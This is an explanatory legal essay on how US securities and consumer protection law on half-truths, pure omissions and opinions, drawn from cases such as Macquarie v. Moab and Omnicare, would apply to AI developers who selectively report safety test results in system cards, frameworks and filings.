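# Half-truths and material omissions: how securities and consumer protection law apply to AI safety claims

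## What AI developers say about safety, and how the law sorts misleading statements

Under United States law, a statement can be deceptive even if every word of it is accurate. Such a statement is usually called a half-truth, and it misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to qualify it. Judges developed the rule against half-truths in disputes over private transactions. Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states later built versions of it into investor and consumer protection law. Those laws apply to artificial intelligence developers as they do to anyone else who sells shares or products. They therefore cover safety claims, meaning anything a developer tells the public or a regulator about a model's risks, tests, safeguards or safety procedures.

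A hypothetical AI developer tests whether a model almost ready for release will help someone make a biological weapon, and the model fails. The developer adjusts the safeguards and runs the tests again, and the model passes. In the release announcement, the developer writes that "the model passed our biosecurity tests" and doesn't mention the first round. The legal question is what kind of statement this is.

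The statement looks like a half-truth, but much depends on what happened between the two rounds of testing. If the staff fixed a real fault and then tested the fixed model, the omission matters fairly little to a reader who wants to know about the released version. If they tried again without changing anything important, "passed" means one pass in two attempts, and most readers would want to know that. Where the statement appears also matters, because different people read different documents.

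### Where developers make safety claims

The sentence would normally appear in a system card, which some companies call a model card. A developer publishes this document with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its first risk report, in February 2026, that it publishes a system card each time it releases a model. The main readers are outside researchers, journalists and the technical staff of business customers. Few ordinary users open a system card, but they may well read a news story based on one.

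A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Frameworks consist mostly of plans, some firmer than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version 3.4 took effect on July 8, separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy also provides for a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Policymakers and safety researchers read frameworks closely, but someone who only sees a headline about a company's safety promises may take the whole framework as binding.

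Risk reports are newer than system cards, which describe one model at its release. In a risk report, a developer assesses the overall danger from its models at a given date. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its policy. Each report covers every model the company has released to the public and some it uses only internally. It includes test results, a description of safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk.

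At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and other staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted one. The public version may leave out more, for reasons that include trade secrets, privacy, legal duties and the danger of helping an attacker. The company commits to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason. Readers are less likely to be misled when they can see that something is missing, and the invented developer's announcement does not mark its omissions.

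Advertising and product pages address consumers, usually in short, general phrases. Executives' interviews, podcasts and social media posts reach everybody, including investors, and often no lawyer checks each sentence.

A company that wants to sell securities to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, and Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of "risk factors", the things that could hurt an investment, out of 335. SpaceX, a rival, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them in its filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's filing includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

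Two opinion pieces criticised Anthropic's IPO filing despite its length. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that it has little on the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the company, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. But risk factors exist to describe threats to an investment, and they are worded accordingly. For example, the filing's passage on models that develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which Ortutay quotes, ends with the possible damage to "our business".

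Developers also report to regulators, some under recent state laws that drew on the voluntary frameworks. The most important reader of these reports may be a single government office, which has more expertise than a consumer but may spend less time on them than a researcher would.

So the same sentence can reach audiences with different background knowledge. A biosecurity researcher probably assumes that a developer tests, fixes and tests again, while a parent choosing a chatbot for a child probably doesn't assume this.

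### Five classes of statement

The definitions of the first three classes below follow *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about silence in securities filings. The example sentences all come from the invented developer, which has run the same two rounds of tests in each example.

A lie is a false statement of fact, such as "The model passed our biosecurity tests at the first attempt" when it did not. In everyday speech, a liar knows that the statement is false. The Court used the word for any untrue statement of fact that the securities rule covers, because the law deals with the speaker's knowledge separately. Fraud also requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness.

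The original sentence, "the model passed our biosecurity tests", is a half-truth if the failed round was important enough to need mentioning. Psychologists use the word "paltering" for deliberately creating a false impression with true statements. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, cites their finding that people consider half-truths less blameworthy than outright lies and feel less guilty about telling them, but the written law does not treat half-truths more leniently.

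A pure omission is silence on a subject, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. If the whole announcement reads, "The model is available today in forty languages," it also omits the failed round, but it contains no statement about safety for that fact to qualify. The line is harder to draw when a developer publishes a long safety section on cyberattacks and fraud but leaves out biology, which could be a pure omission about biology or a half-truth about safety.

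An opinion states the speaker's judgment rather than a plain fact, as in "We believe the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build a biological weapon." Much of what developers publish about severe risks is opinion, as they recognize. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The Supreme Court held in the 2015 *Omnicare* case that words such as "we believe" do not put a statement beyond the law's reach.

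Puffery is praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "Safety is in our DNA." No test could prove that sentence wrong, and courts generally won't hold a company liable for such statements.

The classes can overlap. "We believe our biosecurity testing is thorough" is an opinion, the word "thorough" is partly puffery, and the statement might also be a half-truth if the developer's own testers had complained that they were given only two days.

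### Where the half-truth rule comes from

American law starts from a right to keep quiet. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), which Langevoort retells, a merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which was bound to raise the price of tobacco. He bought a large quantity from Laidlaw without mentioning the news. Chief Justice Marshall rejected the argument that Organ had to volunteer what he knew. But Laidlaw had asked whether there was any news, and Organ had apparently said nothing. The Court sent that part of the case back to decide whether Organ had "imposed" on Laidlaw.

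*Doing Things With Half-Truths* (Azmat, 2025) explains that people have no general duty to disclose information, but those who choose to share some must add whatever is needed to keep it from misleading.

The standard modern wording of the half-truth rule is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Under section 529, a statement that is true "so far as it goes" is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that an omission makes it materially misleading. Section 551(2)(b) treats the same conduct as a failure to disclose. It requires a party to a business transaction to take reasonable care to disclose, before the deal closes, whatever that party knows is necessary to keep a "partial or ambiguous statement of the facts" from misleading. In a drafting note reproduced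 in *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (Lent, 1981), the Institute concedes that this clause duplicates section 529.

*Fought* shows how this works when nobody tells an outright lie. A bank had to approve the payments of a company that owed it more than $1.4 million, and the company's accountants brought the bank lists of checks for approval. The accountants knew that the company's president was diverting money into a personal account but did not tell the bank. The Oregon Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Lent, returned the case to the trial judge to decide whether the accountants had misled the bank on purpose, knowingly or recklessly, any of which would be enough. Justice Linde, concurring, cautioned that the Restatements are not statutes and that a court that quotes one does not make every phrase in it law.

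The best-known example of a half-truth comes from *Junius Construction v. Cohen* (New York Court of Appeals, 1931), a case about a sale of land in Queens, New York. In the contract, the seller disclosed two streets on the city's map that would each take a strip from the edge of the plot if the city opened them, but left out a third, Rutledge Street, which would have cut the plot roughly in half. The buyer, who said the land was for a factory, found the third street in the records before closing, refused to complete the purchase and sued to get the deposit back.

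Judge Cardozo, writing for the court, reasoned that the seller had begun to list projected streets and so "could not fairly stop half way" by naming the harmless ones and omitting the one that mattered. By listing two streets, the seller tacitly represented that there were no others of importance. The court did not decide whether the seller had to mention projected streets at all.

The buyer in *Junius* wanted to get out of the contract, and the New York Court of Appeals held that for this remedy it made no difference whether the seller's silence was "innocent or deceitful". *Junius* was therefore not strictly a fraud case, and a buyer who sues for fraud damages usually has to prove much more. For example, *Misrepresentation* (2021), a Massachusetts model jury instruction, requires the plaintiff to prove a false statement, which can be a misleading half-truth, about a fact important to the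 plaintiff's decision. The defendant must have known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its falsity, and must have intended the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have reasonably relied on the statement and been injured as a result.

The Supreme Court repeated the example of the streets in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) and applied the half-truth rule outside real estate. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by Massachusetts' public health insurance, had been treated at a mental health clinic and died after a seizure in 2009. According to her family's complaint, only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed the government using codes for services such as individual therapy, and staff had obtained identification numbers that corresponded to particular job titles. The family sued under the False Claims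 Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

The Court held that bills of this kind could be half-truths. Anyone who read that a social worker had counselled a teenager would probably assume that the social worker had the required qualifications. The Court took the family's allegations as true for the appeal and sent the case back without finding that the company had committed fraud.

In a footnote that bears directly on safety reporting, the Court in *Escobar* rejected Universal Health's argument that a partial disclosure is fraudulent only if the speaker discloses some of the bad news and withholds the rest, as the seller in Queens did. It quoted the Restatement's commentary, under which a statement containing "only favorable matters" can be as false as one whose every fact is untrue. So a developer that publishes only passing test results can't defend itself by saying it disclosed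 none of the failures.

Langevoort asks why a reasonable person should read more into a sentence than it contains, especially when the speaker has something to sell. His answer is trust. Suppose a stranger asks a local the way to a restaurant, and the local gives perfect directions without mentioning that it has closed. The stranger is misled because people who ask for help expect the answer to serve their purpose. He thinks the burden should fall most heavily on a company when its audience has no practical way to check whether its account is complete. Most readers of a safety test are largely in that position, since they cannot run the test themselves or find out how many times the developer ran it.

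### The legal routes

A stranger who read one sentence in a system card would struggle to prove every element of common-law fraud. Statutes provide other grounds for liability, and they relax different elements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers misleading registration statements, and section 17(a) of the same act covers fraud in offering or selling securities. Rule 10b-5(b), which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits false statements and half-truths in connection with buying or selling any security. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar consumer protection law.

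| Route | Who can sue | Whom the statement must mislead | Is intent needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 11 | Investors who bought securities issued under the registration statement | A reasonable investor; the buyer usually need not prove having read the document | No. The issuer is liable even for an honest mistake; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing reasonable care |
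| Rule 10b-5(b) | Investors who bought or sold; the SEC | A reasonable investor; private plaintiffs must also prove reliance, which courts often presume for widely traded shares | Yes, scienter |
| Section 17(a) | The SEC; most courts do not let private investors sue | A reasonable investor in an offer or sale | Depends on the clause; for half-truths, negligence is enough |
| FTC Act, section 5 | The FTC only | Consumers acting reasonably; the FTC need not show that anyone was in fact deceived | No |
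| State consumer protection law | The state attorney general; in most states, consumers as well | Usually a reasonable consumer, with variations between states | Usually not, though some states require it for certain claims or penalties |

Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for wilful violations of the securities laws.

Which law in this table applies to the invented sentence would depend on where the developer put it. In the registration statement, it could make the company liable under section 11 regardless of anyone's motives. On a web page, it would normally fall outside section 11, and an investor would have to sue under Rule 10b-5(b) and prove scienter. A developer still raising money privately has no registration statement, but its shares are securities, so Rule 10b-5(b) applies to what it tells its investors.

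## Silence and half-truths: Macquarie v. Moab

Until 2024, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether investors could sue a company under Rule 10b-5(b) simply for not disclosing something the SEC required it to disclose. In *Macquarie*, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that they could not, because the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

### The sulphur cap that Macquarie did not mention

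Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a subsidiary that stored liquids in bulk for other companies. One of the liquids was No. 6 fuel oil, a by-product of refining. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule, known as IMO 2020, that capped the sulphur content of ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. No. 6 fuel oil typically contains close to 3%. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its later public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was in structural decline. Its share price fell by about 41%.

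Moab Partners, an investor, sued, alleging that No. 6 fuel oil was the subsidiary's largest single product and that Macquarie had concealed this. Part of its case rested on Item 303, an SEC disclosure rule that governs the section of annual and quarterly reports in which managers discuss the company's results. They must describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales, revenue or income.

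The SEC has explained how managers should apply this rule to a new law that may not take effect. They first ask whether the law is reasonably likely to take effect, and if it isn't, they need not disclose it. If they can't rule that out, they must assume the law will take effect and disclose it unless a material effect on the company's finances is not reasonably likely. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied these steps in *City of Riviera Beach General Employees Retirement System v. Macquarie* (2022) and concluded that, on the facts Moab alleged, Macquarie's managers could not reasonably have dismissed the sulphur cap as unimportant.

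Item 303 concerns a company's finances, so it would cover an AI developer's bad safety result only if the result threatened the business, for example because it was likely to delay a major product for a long time.

The Second Circuit treated the missing disclosure as enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if the omission made no statement in Macquarie's filings misleading. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, had held in 2014 that Item 303 creates no duty to disclose under that rule. The Third Circuit had held in 2000 that a breach of Item 303 does not "inevitably" violate the rule. The Supreme Court took the case to resolve this conflict.

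### Why silence was not enough

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the Court, began with the wording of Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits making untrue statements of material fact and leaving out a material fact necessary "to make the statements made . . . not misleading". The second prohibition applies only if there is a statement that the omission makes misleading. A company that never files its management discussion has withheld everything that Item 303 requires, but it has made no statement there that the missing facts could qualify.

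Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission. If he tells them he had dessert, that is a half-truth, because the statement is accurate but his parents will imagine a slice.

The Court then compared the rule with section 11, which applies to registration statements. Section 11 makes companies liable for omitting a material fact "required to be stated therein", and separately for omitting one needed to keep the document from misleading. Rule 10b-5(b) has no counterpart to the first provision. The Court took this difference as evidence that Congress knew how to create liability for silence and had not done so in the statute behind the rule.

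| What the company did | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11, for registration statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated a material fact falsely | Covered | Covered |
| Left out a material fact needed to keep a statement from misleading | Covered | Covered |
| Left out a material fact that the SEC's rules required, without making any statement misleading | Not covered | Covered |
| Left out a material fact that no rule required, without making any statement misleading | Not covered | Not covered |

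The Court based its decision on the third row. It had written in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that silence, "absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading", but this doesn't imply that silence is misleading whenever there is such a duty. A person who never files a required tax return breaks the law without making a false statement. Similarly, a company can violate Item 303 without saying anything that misleads investors.

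Moab and the federal government, which supported it on this point, reasonably replied that investors know Item 303 requires companies to describe all known trends of this kind. When investors read a management discussion that covers some trends, they will assume there are no others. This is close to Judge Cardozo's reasoning about the seller who listed two projected streets and left out the third. The Court answered that the argument would read the words "statements made" out of the rule and turn a prohibition on fraud into a general disclosure requirement. It added that section 11's extra clause would be pointless, because every omission of a required fact would already be a half-truth. The Court did not dispute the claim about how investors read these filings, but rejected the argument because of the rule's text and its place among the other securities laws.

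Moab also warned that companies would enjoy "broad immunity" for fraudulently withholding information the law required them to disclose. The Court responded that investors can still sue if a breach of Item 303 makes one of the company's statements a half-truth, and that the SEC can enforce Item 303 directly.

The reasoning also applies to disclosure duties outside Item 303. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* (2024) that failing to meet any disclosure duty is no longer enough, on its own, for an investor's claim under Rule 10b-5(b). If another law required an AI developer to publish a safety report and the developer published nothing, it would have broken that law, but investors could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b) for the silence alone.

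A company preparing to go public can't rely on *Macquarie* for its registration statement. The SEC's rules for these statements include Item 303 and Item 105, which calls for a discussion of the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. Investors in the investment app Robinhood alleged that the registration statement for its initial public offering concealed material financial information from a quarter that was not yet over, according to A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Vacates In Part Dismissal Of Proposed Securities Class Action* (2025). In August 2025, a divided Ninth Circuit panel sent part of the case back because the trial court had used the wrong legal standards for section 11's ban on misleading omissions and for Item 303, Mealey's (2025) reported.

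### What the Court left open

In its second footnote, the Court left three questions undecided: what counts as "statements made", when an omission turns a statement into a half-truth, and whether companies can be liable for pure omissions under Rules 10b-5(a) and (c). Those two clauses prohibit schemes to defraud and practices that operate as a fraud. Neither contains the words "statements made", so they might seem an obvious way around the ruling.

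Cleary Gottlieb considers that route closed for now in the Second Circuit, which held in *SEC v. Rio Tinto* (2022) that misstatements and omissions alone can't amount to a scheme. But the point is unsettled, as Moab's own case shows. In August 2024, after the Supreme Court returned the case, the Second Circuit revived Moab's claims under Rules 10b-5(a) and (c). Six weeks later, in October, it replaced that order with an amended one that left any such theories to the trial judge.

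The half-truth question mattered more to the parties. Shortly after the Supreme Court's decision, law professor Ronald Mann wrote in *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts* that the ruling's importance was unclear, since Moab might be able to revise its complaint to allege that the missing facts had made Macquarie's filings misleading. But Moab had already made that argument, and the Second Circuit had accepted it in 2022.

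Macquarie described its subsidiary's customers to investors but, according to Moab, left out that they included speculative traders, who typically move in and out of the market to exploit short-term opportunities. The law firm Cadwalader recounts that the trial judge called the company's statements "milquetoast" and found nothing misleading in them. The Second Circuit disagreed because Macquarie, once it chose to speak about its customers, had to include the material facts that investors needed to judge the risk. Its general warnings about "changes in government regulations" did not cure the omission, because investors could not learn from them how exposed the business already was.

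The Supreme Court had not reviewed this part of the decision, so in October 2024 the Second Circuit restored the half-truth and section 11 claims and dismissed only the claims based on pure omissions. Macquarie still faced most of the lawsuit despite its unanimous Supreme Court win. Neither court decided whether Macquarie had misled anyone, since at that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

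### How closely the omitted fact must fit

Most disputes after *Macquarie* therefore concern how the omitted fact relates to what the company said. At the Supreme Court hearing, Macquarie's lawyer argued that an omission can make a statement misleading only if the missing fact is "like in kind in both subject matter and specificity". Moab's lawyer proposed a looser test, requiring only that the fact concern the same subject, broadly defined. The Court adopted neither test. According to Katten's *Half-Truths* (2026), a law firm's commentary, apparently no court ruled on the question in those terms until January 2026.

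In *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Systems Corporation* (2026), the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors. Alliance Data had turned its customer loyalty business into a separate listed company, which then lost large clients, and its share price collapsed. Investors complained that they had heard about a "stable client base" and "deep, long-standing relationships", but not about the clients the business was losing. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Class Action* quotes these phrases from the case. The court held that a statement can't be a half-truth if the words and the omitted facts are at different "levels of generality", and that there must be "a reasonably close fit" between them.

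Katten's commentator thinks this is right and hopes it will stop plaintiffs from defining a statement's subject so broadly that almost any omission makes it a half-truth. But the result is hard to square with the Second Circuit's order in Moab's case, where general remarks about customers were enough to require disclosure of a more specific fact about who some of them were. The order is not binding precedent, and the Second Circuit also accepts that a company need not disclose every fact about a subject it has raised. Still, the two courts seem to disagree about when a statement is too general to require disclosure of specific bad news.

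The disagreement matters most when an AI developer makes broad claims. Suppose a developer writes, "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release," and doesn't mention that its newest model failed a biosecurity test. The failure concerns the same broad subject, so Moab's test might cover it. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, a court would probably find that one result is too loosely related to a general description of the testing programme. If the developer instead writes, "The model passed our biosecurity tests," the failure is related closely enough to the claim under either approach.

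Courts also read a statement in context. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), a case about the slogan "Tongue and Done" for an opioid tablet. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Ninth Circuit says improper drug marketing slogan does not suffice*, takes the case to mean that courts must presume that a reasonable investor acts with care and looks for relevant information. A developer could use that presumption to defend a short claim in an announcement that omitted a failed test if the failure appeared in a system card that investors could easily find. The presumption would help little if the developer had not published the failure anywhere.

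### Rats, heart attacks and side effects

Two Ninth Circuit cases are particularly close to selective safety reporting, because both concern obesity drug companies that cited scientific evidence of safety and left out evidence that undermined it.

*Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016) concerned lorcaserin, a drug for which Arena was seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Arena's executives told investors that animal studies were among the evidence for the drug's safety. They did not mention that rats in a long-term study had developed tumours, or that the FDA was concerned enough to ask for updates on the study every two months. When the FDA published documents about the rat study in September 2010, Arena's share price fell by about 40%.

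Arena had a theory that the tumours posed no danger to humans. The trial judge dismissed the case because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated it. Arena's executives had been free to say nothing about animal studies, but once they cited the studies as support, they had to mention the one that worried the regulator.

AI developers will often be in Arena's position, with a bad result that they sincerely believe was caused by a faulty test. For example, a model might appear to assist with a cyberattack only because the evaluators accidentally left the solution in its files. After *Arena*, a developer that publicly relies on its other cyber tests would be safer publishing the bad result with the explanation, so that readers can judge it.

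The second case is *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (Tashima, 2018), whose facts are given here as the investors alleged them. The FDA had required Orexigen to test whether its drug Contrave increased the risk of heart attacks and similar events, and an independent committee oversaw the trial. Orexigen received interim results in confidence after a quarter of the planned number of events had occurred. Patients on Contrave had suffered 41% fewer events than those on a placebo. In June 2014, the FDA warned two executives that these early figures were highly uncertain and likely to change.

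In March 2015, Orexigen published early trial results in an SEC filing, with a graph. Its shares had closed at $5.79 the day before and rose to a peak of $9.37. Later that month, the committee told Orexigen that the apparent benefit had disappeared by the halfway point of the trial. On May 8, Orexigen mentioned the trial in two SEC filings but left out the new results. The committee's chairman made them public four days later.

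Judge Tashima, writing for the court, considered each statement separately and reached different conclusions about different omissions. In the March filing, Orexigen had called the results "early" and "preliminary", and the trial judge thought this was enough warning. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that warning investors that data might change is different from telling them that it is already highly uncertain and likely to change. A jury might still find the warnings adequate, but the investors had a plausible claim.

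Orexigen's earlier figures still accurately described the first quarter of the trial. The court held that this did not matter, because the company had promoted those figures and now had halfway results that reduced their value. One of its May filings warned that new data "may be inconsistent" with the earlier success when, according to the complaint, the company already knew the data were inconsistent.

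This part of the decision goes further than the Sixth Circuit might. One of the two May filings did little more than list the trial among Orexigen's other trials, and the Ninth Circuit connected that brief reference to the favourable figures from March. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so its reading may well apply in a suit against either of them. The cautious course for a developer that has publicised a good safety result is to assume that it must disclose a later result that overturns the first the next time it discusses the model's safety with investors.

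The same court found another omission too remote. Orexigen had allegedly broken its confidentiality agreement with the clinical trial's supervisors by publishing the interim figures. This could have had serious consequences for the company and its shareholders, but Orexigen had never boasted of having permission to publish, so leaving out the breach did not make any of its statements misleading. After the case went back, the trial court used similar reasoning to reject a claim that Orexigen should have disclosed its failure to notify its commercial partner, according to Midpage's *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics, Inc*.

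Even a short, accurate sentence can mislead investors. Orexigen wrote in a press release that the US patent office "published the patent" containing the results. The company had first asked the office to keep the application confidential and later asked it to publish. The court thought the sentence could have misled investors about Orexigen's part in releasing the data.

Orexigen also argued that confidentiality prevented it from disclosing the halfway results. The court was unpersuaded because the company had ignored the agreement when the results were good. An AI developer whose contract with an outside tester restricts publication could face the same difficulty if it released only the tester's favourable findings.

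The ruling only allowed the case to continue. It covered three executives but not Orexigen, which had filed for bankruptcy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi (2019) reported.

Drug companies have also won such cases. In December 2007, Rigel Pharmaceuticals announced trial results for an arthritis drug in a press release that listed "the most common clinically meaningful adverse events", including a fall in white blood cells and stomach problems. Investors sued over safety results it had left out, arguing that a company that discloses any safety information from a trial must disclose all the material safety information. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Rigel Pharmaceuticals* (2012). *Rigel Securities Litigation*, an account by Cooley, the firm that defended the company, quotes the court's conclusion that a company need not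 disclose "every safety-related result from a clinical trial" if the omissions don't make its actual statements misleading. This holds even if investors would have considered the missing results important.

*Rigel* is consistent with the other two cases. A reader who sees a list of the most common side effects has no reason to think the list is complete. Arena's investors, by contrast, allegedly heard that animal studies supported the drug when an important one raised doubts about it, and Orexigen's investors saw a heart benefit that had disappeared in later data from the same trial.

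### A missing system card and a partial one

Suppose two publicly traded AI developers each test whether a new model will help with cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. Both models do well on the first two tests and badly on the third, and both companies release their models anyway.

The first developer publishes no system card and says nothing to anyone about the model's safety. An investor who later loses money can't identify a statement that the failed test would qualify, so a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) fails, however important the result was and even if every competitor publishes system cards. The investor might argue that readers expect a card and would take its absence to mean that there was nothing to report. The Supreme Court's definition of a pure omission leaves some room for this argument, because it covers only silence without any particular meaning. But Moab made a similar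 argument based on a binding SEC rule and lost, so an argument based on industry custom seems even weaker. The investor would do better to search the company's earlier statements. If the developer had told investors that it doesn't release models that fail its biosecurity tests, for instance, the failed test would bear directly on that statement.

The second developer publishes a card that covers the cyberattack and fraud tests and leaves out biology. Whether this is a half-truth depends on how the card describes its contents. If it says, "This card presents our results on cyberattacks and fraud," the case resembles Rigel, and an investor's claim would probably fail. If it says, "We tested the model for severe risks and found no serious problems," the failed biology test contradicts the natural meaning of the sentence, and an investor would have a much better case. The risk is highest if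 the card has a biology section that reports only some easier tests that the model passed. The developer would then be citing some of its biological evidence while withholding the part that undermines it, much as Arena allegedly did with its animal studies.

The second developer has told the public more than the first, but it is the only one that has to worry about Rule 10b-5(b). The Ninth Circuit came close to acknowledging this in *Berson v. Applied Signal Technology* (2008), on which Tashima relied in *Orexigen*. A government contractor had published backlog figures that allegedly included contracts on which its clients had already ordered it to stop work. The court observed that if the contractor had published no backlog figures, its silence about the stop-work orders "might not have misled anyone". A company's lawyers can reasonably conclude that the safest system card is a short one,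 or none, which is a problem for anyone who wants developers to publish more.

That advice would not protect a developer from section 11 if the SEC's rules required the missing fact in a registration statement. Consumer law has its own version of the distinction between silence and half-truths, which the FTC set out in *International Harvester* (1984). Complete silence is also hard to maintain. On a conference call in May 2015, an analyst asked Orexigen about the halfway results. An executive declined to go into details, but then added that the company would announce any change in the status of the earlier analysis. The Ninth Circuit thought a listener could reasonably have taken this to mean that the earlier favorable results still held.

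A developer that wants to publish its favourable results can also remove most of the risk by adding the unfavourable ones. For the model that failed its first round of biosecurity tests, one more clause might be enough: "The model passed our biosecurity tests after failing an earlier round." After *Orexigen*, a general caution that test results are preliminary would be a poor substitute, since the developer already knows about the failure.

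## Opinions about safety: Omnicare

A developer can report whether a model passed a biosecurity test, but no test shows whether the model's overall risk is low. To reach that conclusion, someone has to judge how much each result matters, how well the safeguards will hold and what the tests might have missed. Developers therefore tend to state their most important safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low".

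In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company is not liable merely because its opinion turned out to be wrong, but that the words "we believe" do not automatically protect it from liability. Liability for every mistaken opinion would lead a careful developer to publish no risk assessments, while automatic protection would lead a company's lawyers to add "we believe" to every sentence of a safety document.

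### Two sentences about kickbacks

Omnicare supplied medicines to residents of nursing homes and received payments from drug manufacturers. In the registration statement for a 2005 share offering, it gave two opinions. It believed that its contracts and pharmacy practices complied with federal and state law, and that its contracts with manufacturers were "legally and economically valid arrangements" that brought value to patients. The federal government later sued the company over the payments. Public Citizen's *Omnicare Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* recounts that pension funds that held Omnicare's shares then sued under section 11, alleging that the company had taken illegal kickbacks.

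The trial judge dismissed the case because the funds had not shown that Omnicare knew its statements were untrue, according to White & Case's *The US Supreme Court Clarifies When Issuers May Be Liable for Opinions*. The Sixth Circuit reversed. It agreed that the two sentences were opinions but held that the funds only had to show that the opinions were wrong, because section 11 has no intent requirement.

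Justice Kagan, writing for seven of the nine justices, illustrated the error with the example of a chief executive who sells televisions. If the executive states, "The TVs we manufacture have the highest resolution available on the market," and a competitor released a sharper set a month earlier, her statement is false, even if she hasn't heard about the other set. If she says only that she *believes* her televisions have the highest resolution, her belief is mistaken, but she does hold it, and the words "I believe" tell listeners that she might be wrong.

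The Sixth Circuit had in effect treated a statement of opinion as a statement of fact. A company can be liable for an honest mistake of fact, but not every honest mistake in its judgement is a misstatement of fact.

### How an opinion can create liability

The Court still left investors three ways to sue over an opinion, according to a Cleary Gottlieb note on the case. One is to show that the speaker did not hold the opinion. Anyone who says "I believe" states at least one fact, that they hold the belief. If the television executive secretly thinks a rival's picture is sharper, that statement is false. The pension funds could not use this argument because they had expressly disclaimed any allegation of fraud in their complaint.

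An opinion can also contain a factual claim. The executive might say that she believes her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology to which our competitors do not have access". If the company has no such technology, that part of the sentence is false, even if she sincerely holds the opinion. Safety documents contain many such sentences. A developer might write, "We believe the model can't help a novice build a biological weapon, because outside experts tried for six weeks and failed." If the experts had only two weeks, the developer would have made a false statement of fact.

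The last route to liability, and the most important for selective safety reporting, is the half-truth rule applied to opinions. A listener can infer something from an opinion about how the speaker formed it. The Court's example was a company that writes, "We believe our conduct is lawful." An investor knows that legal opinions can prove wrong, but probably expects the company to have made "some meaningful legal inquiry" first. If the company never consulted a lawyer, the statement could be misleading even though the managers believe it.

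The same sentence could mislead if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the managers knew that the federal government took the opposite view. The Court said that an investor expects the opinion to be one that "fairly aligns" with the information the company had at the time. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) describes the relevant facts as those about the company's "inquiry into, or knowledge concerning, the opinion". An investor has a claim if the company left out such facts and they conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the statement.

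The hypothetical AI developer from the first section wrote, "We believe the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build a biological weapon." A reasonable reader would assume that the developer had tested the model on biology. If it hadn't, or if its biosecurity staff had told management that the model did give meaningful help, the developer would be like the company that never consulted its lawyers or ignored their advice.

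### What the Court did not require

The Court limited this last route by holding that a company does not have to disclose every fact that cuts against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a business practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company may say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Investors understand that people often form opinions by weighing competing facts, which is one reason for using the word "believe".

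At a large AI developer, somebody will disagree with almost any conclusion about severe risk. *Omnicare* doesn't require the developer to publish every objection. Omitting a dissent from someone who ran the relevant tests would be harder to justify than omitting one from a colleague who had only read the summary, because the Court expected judges to consider the status and expertise of whoever gave the warning.

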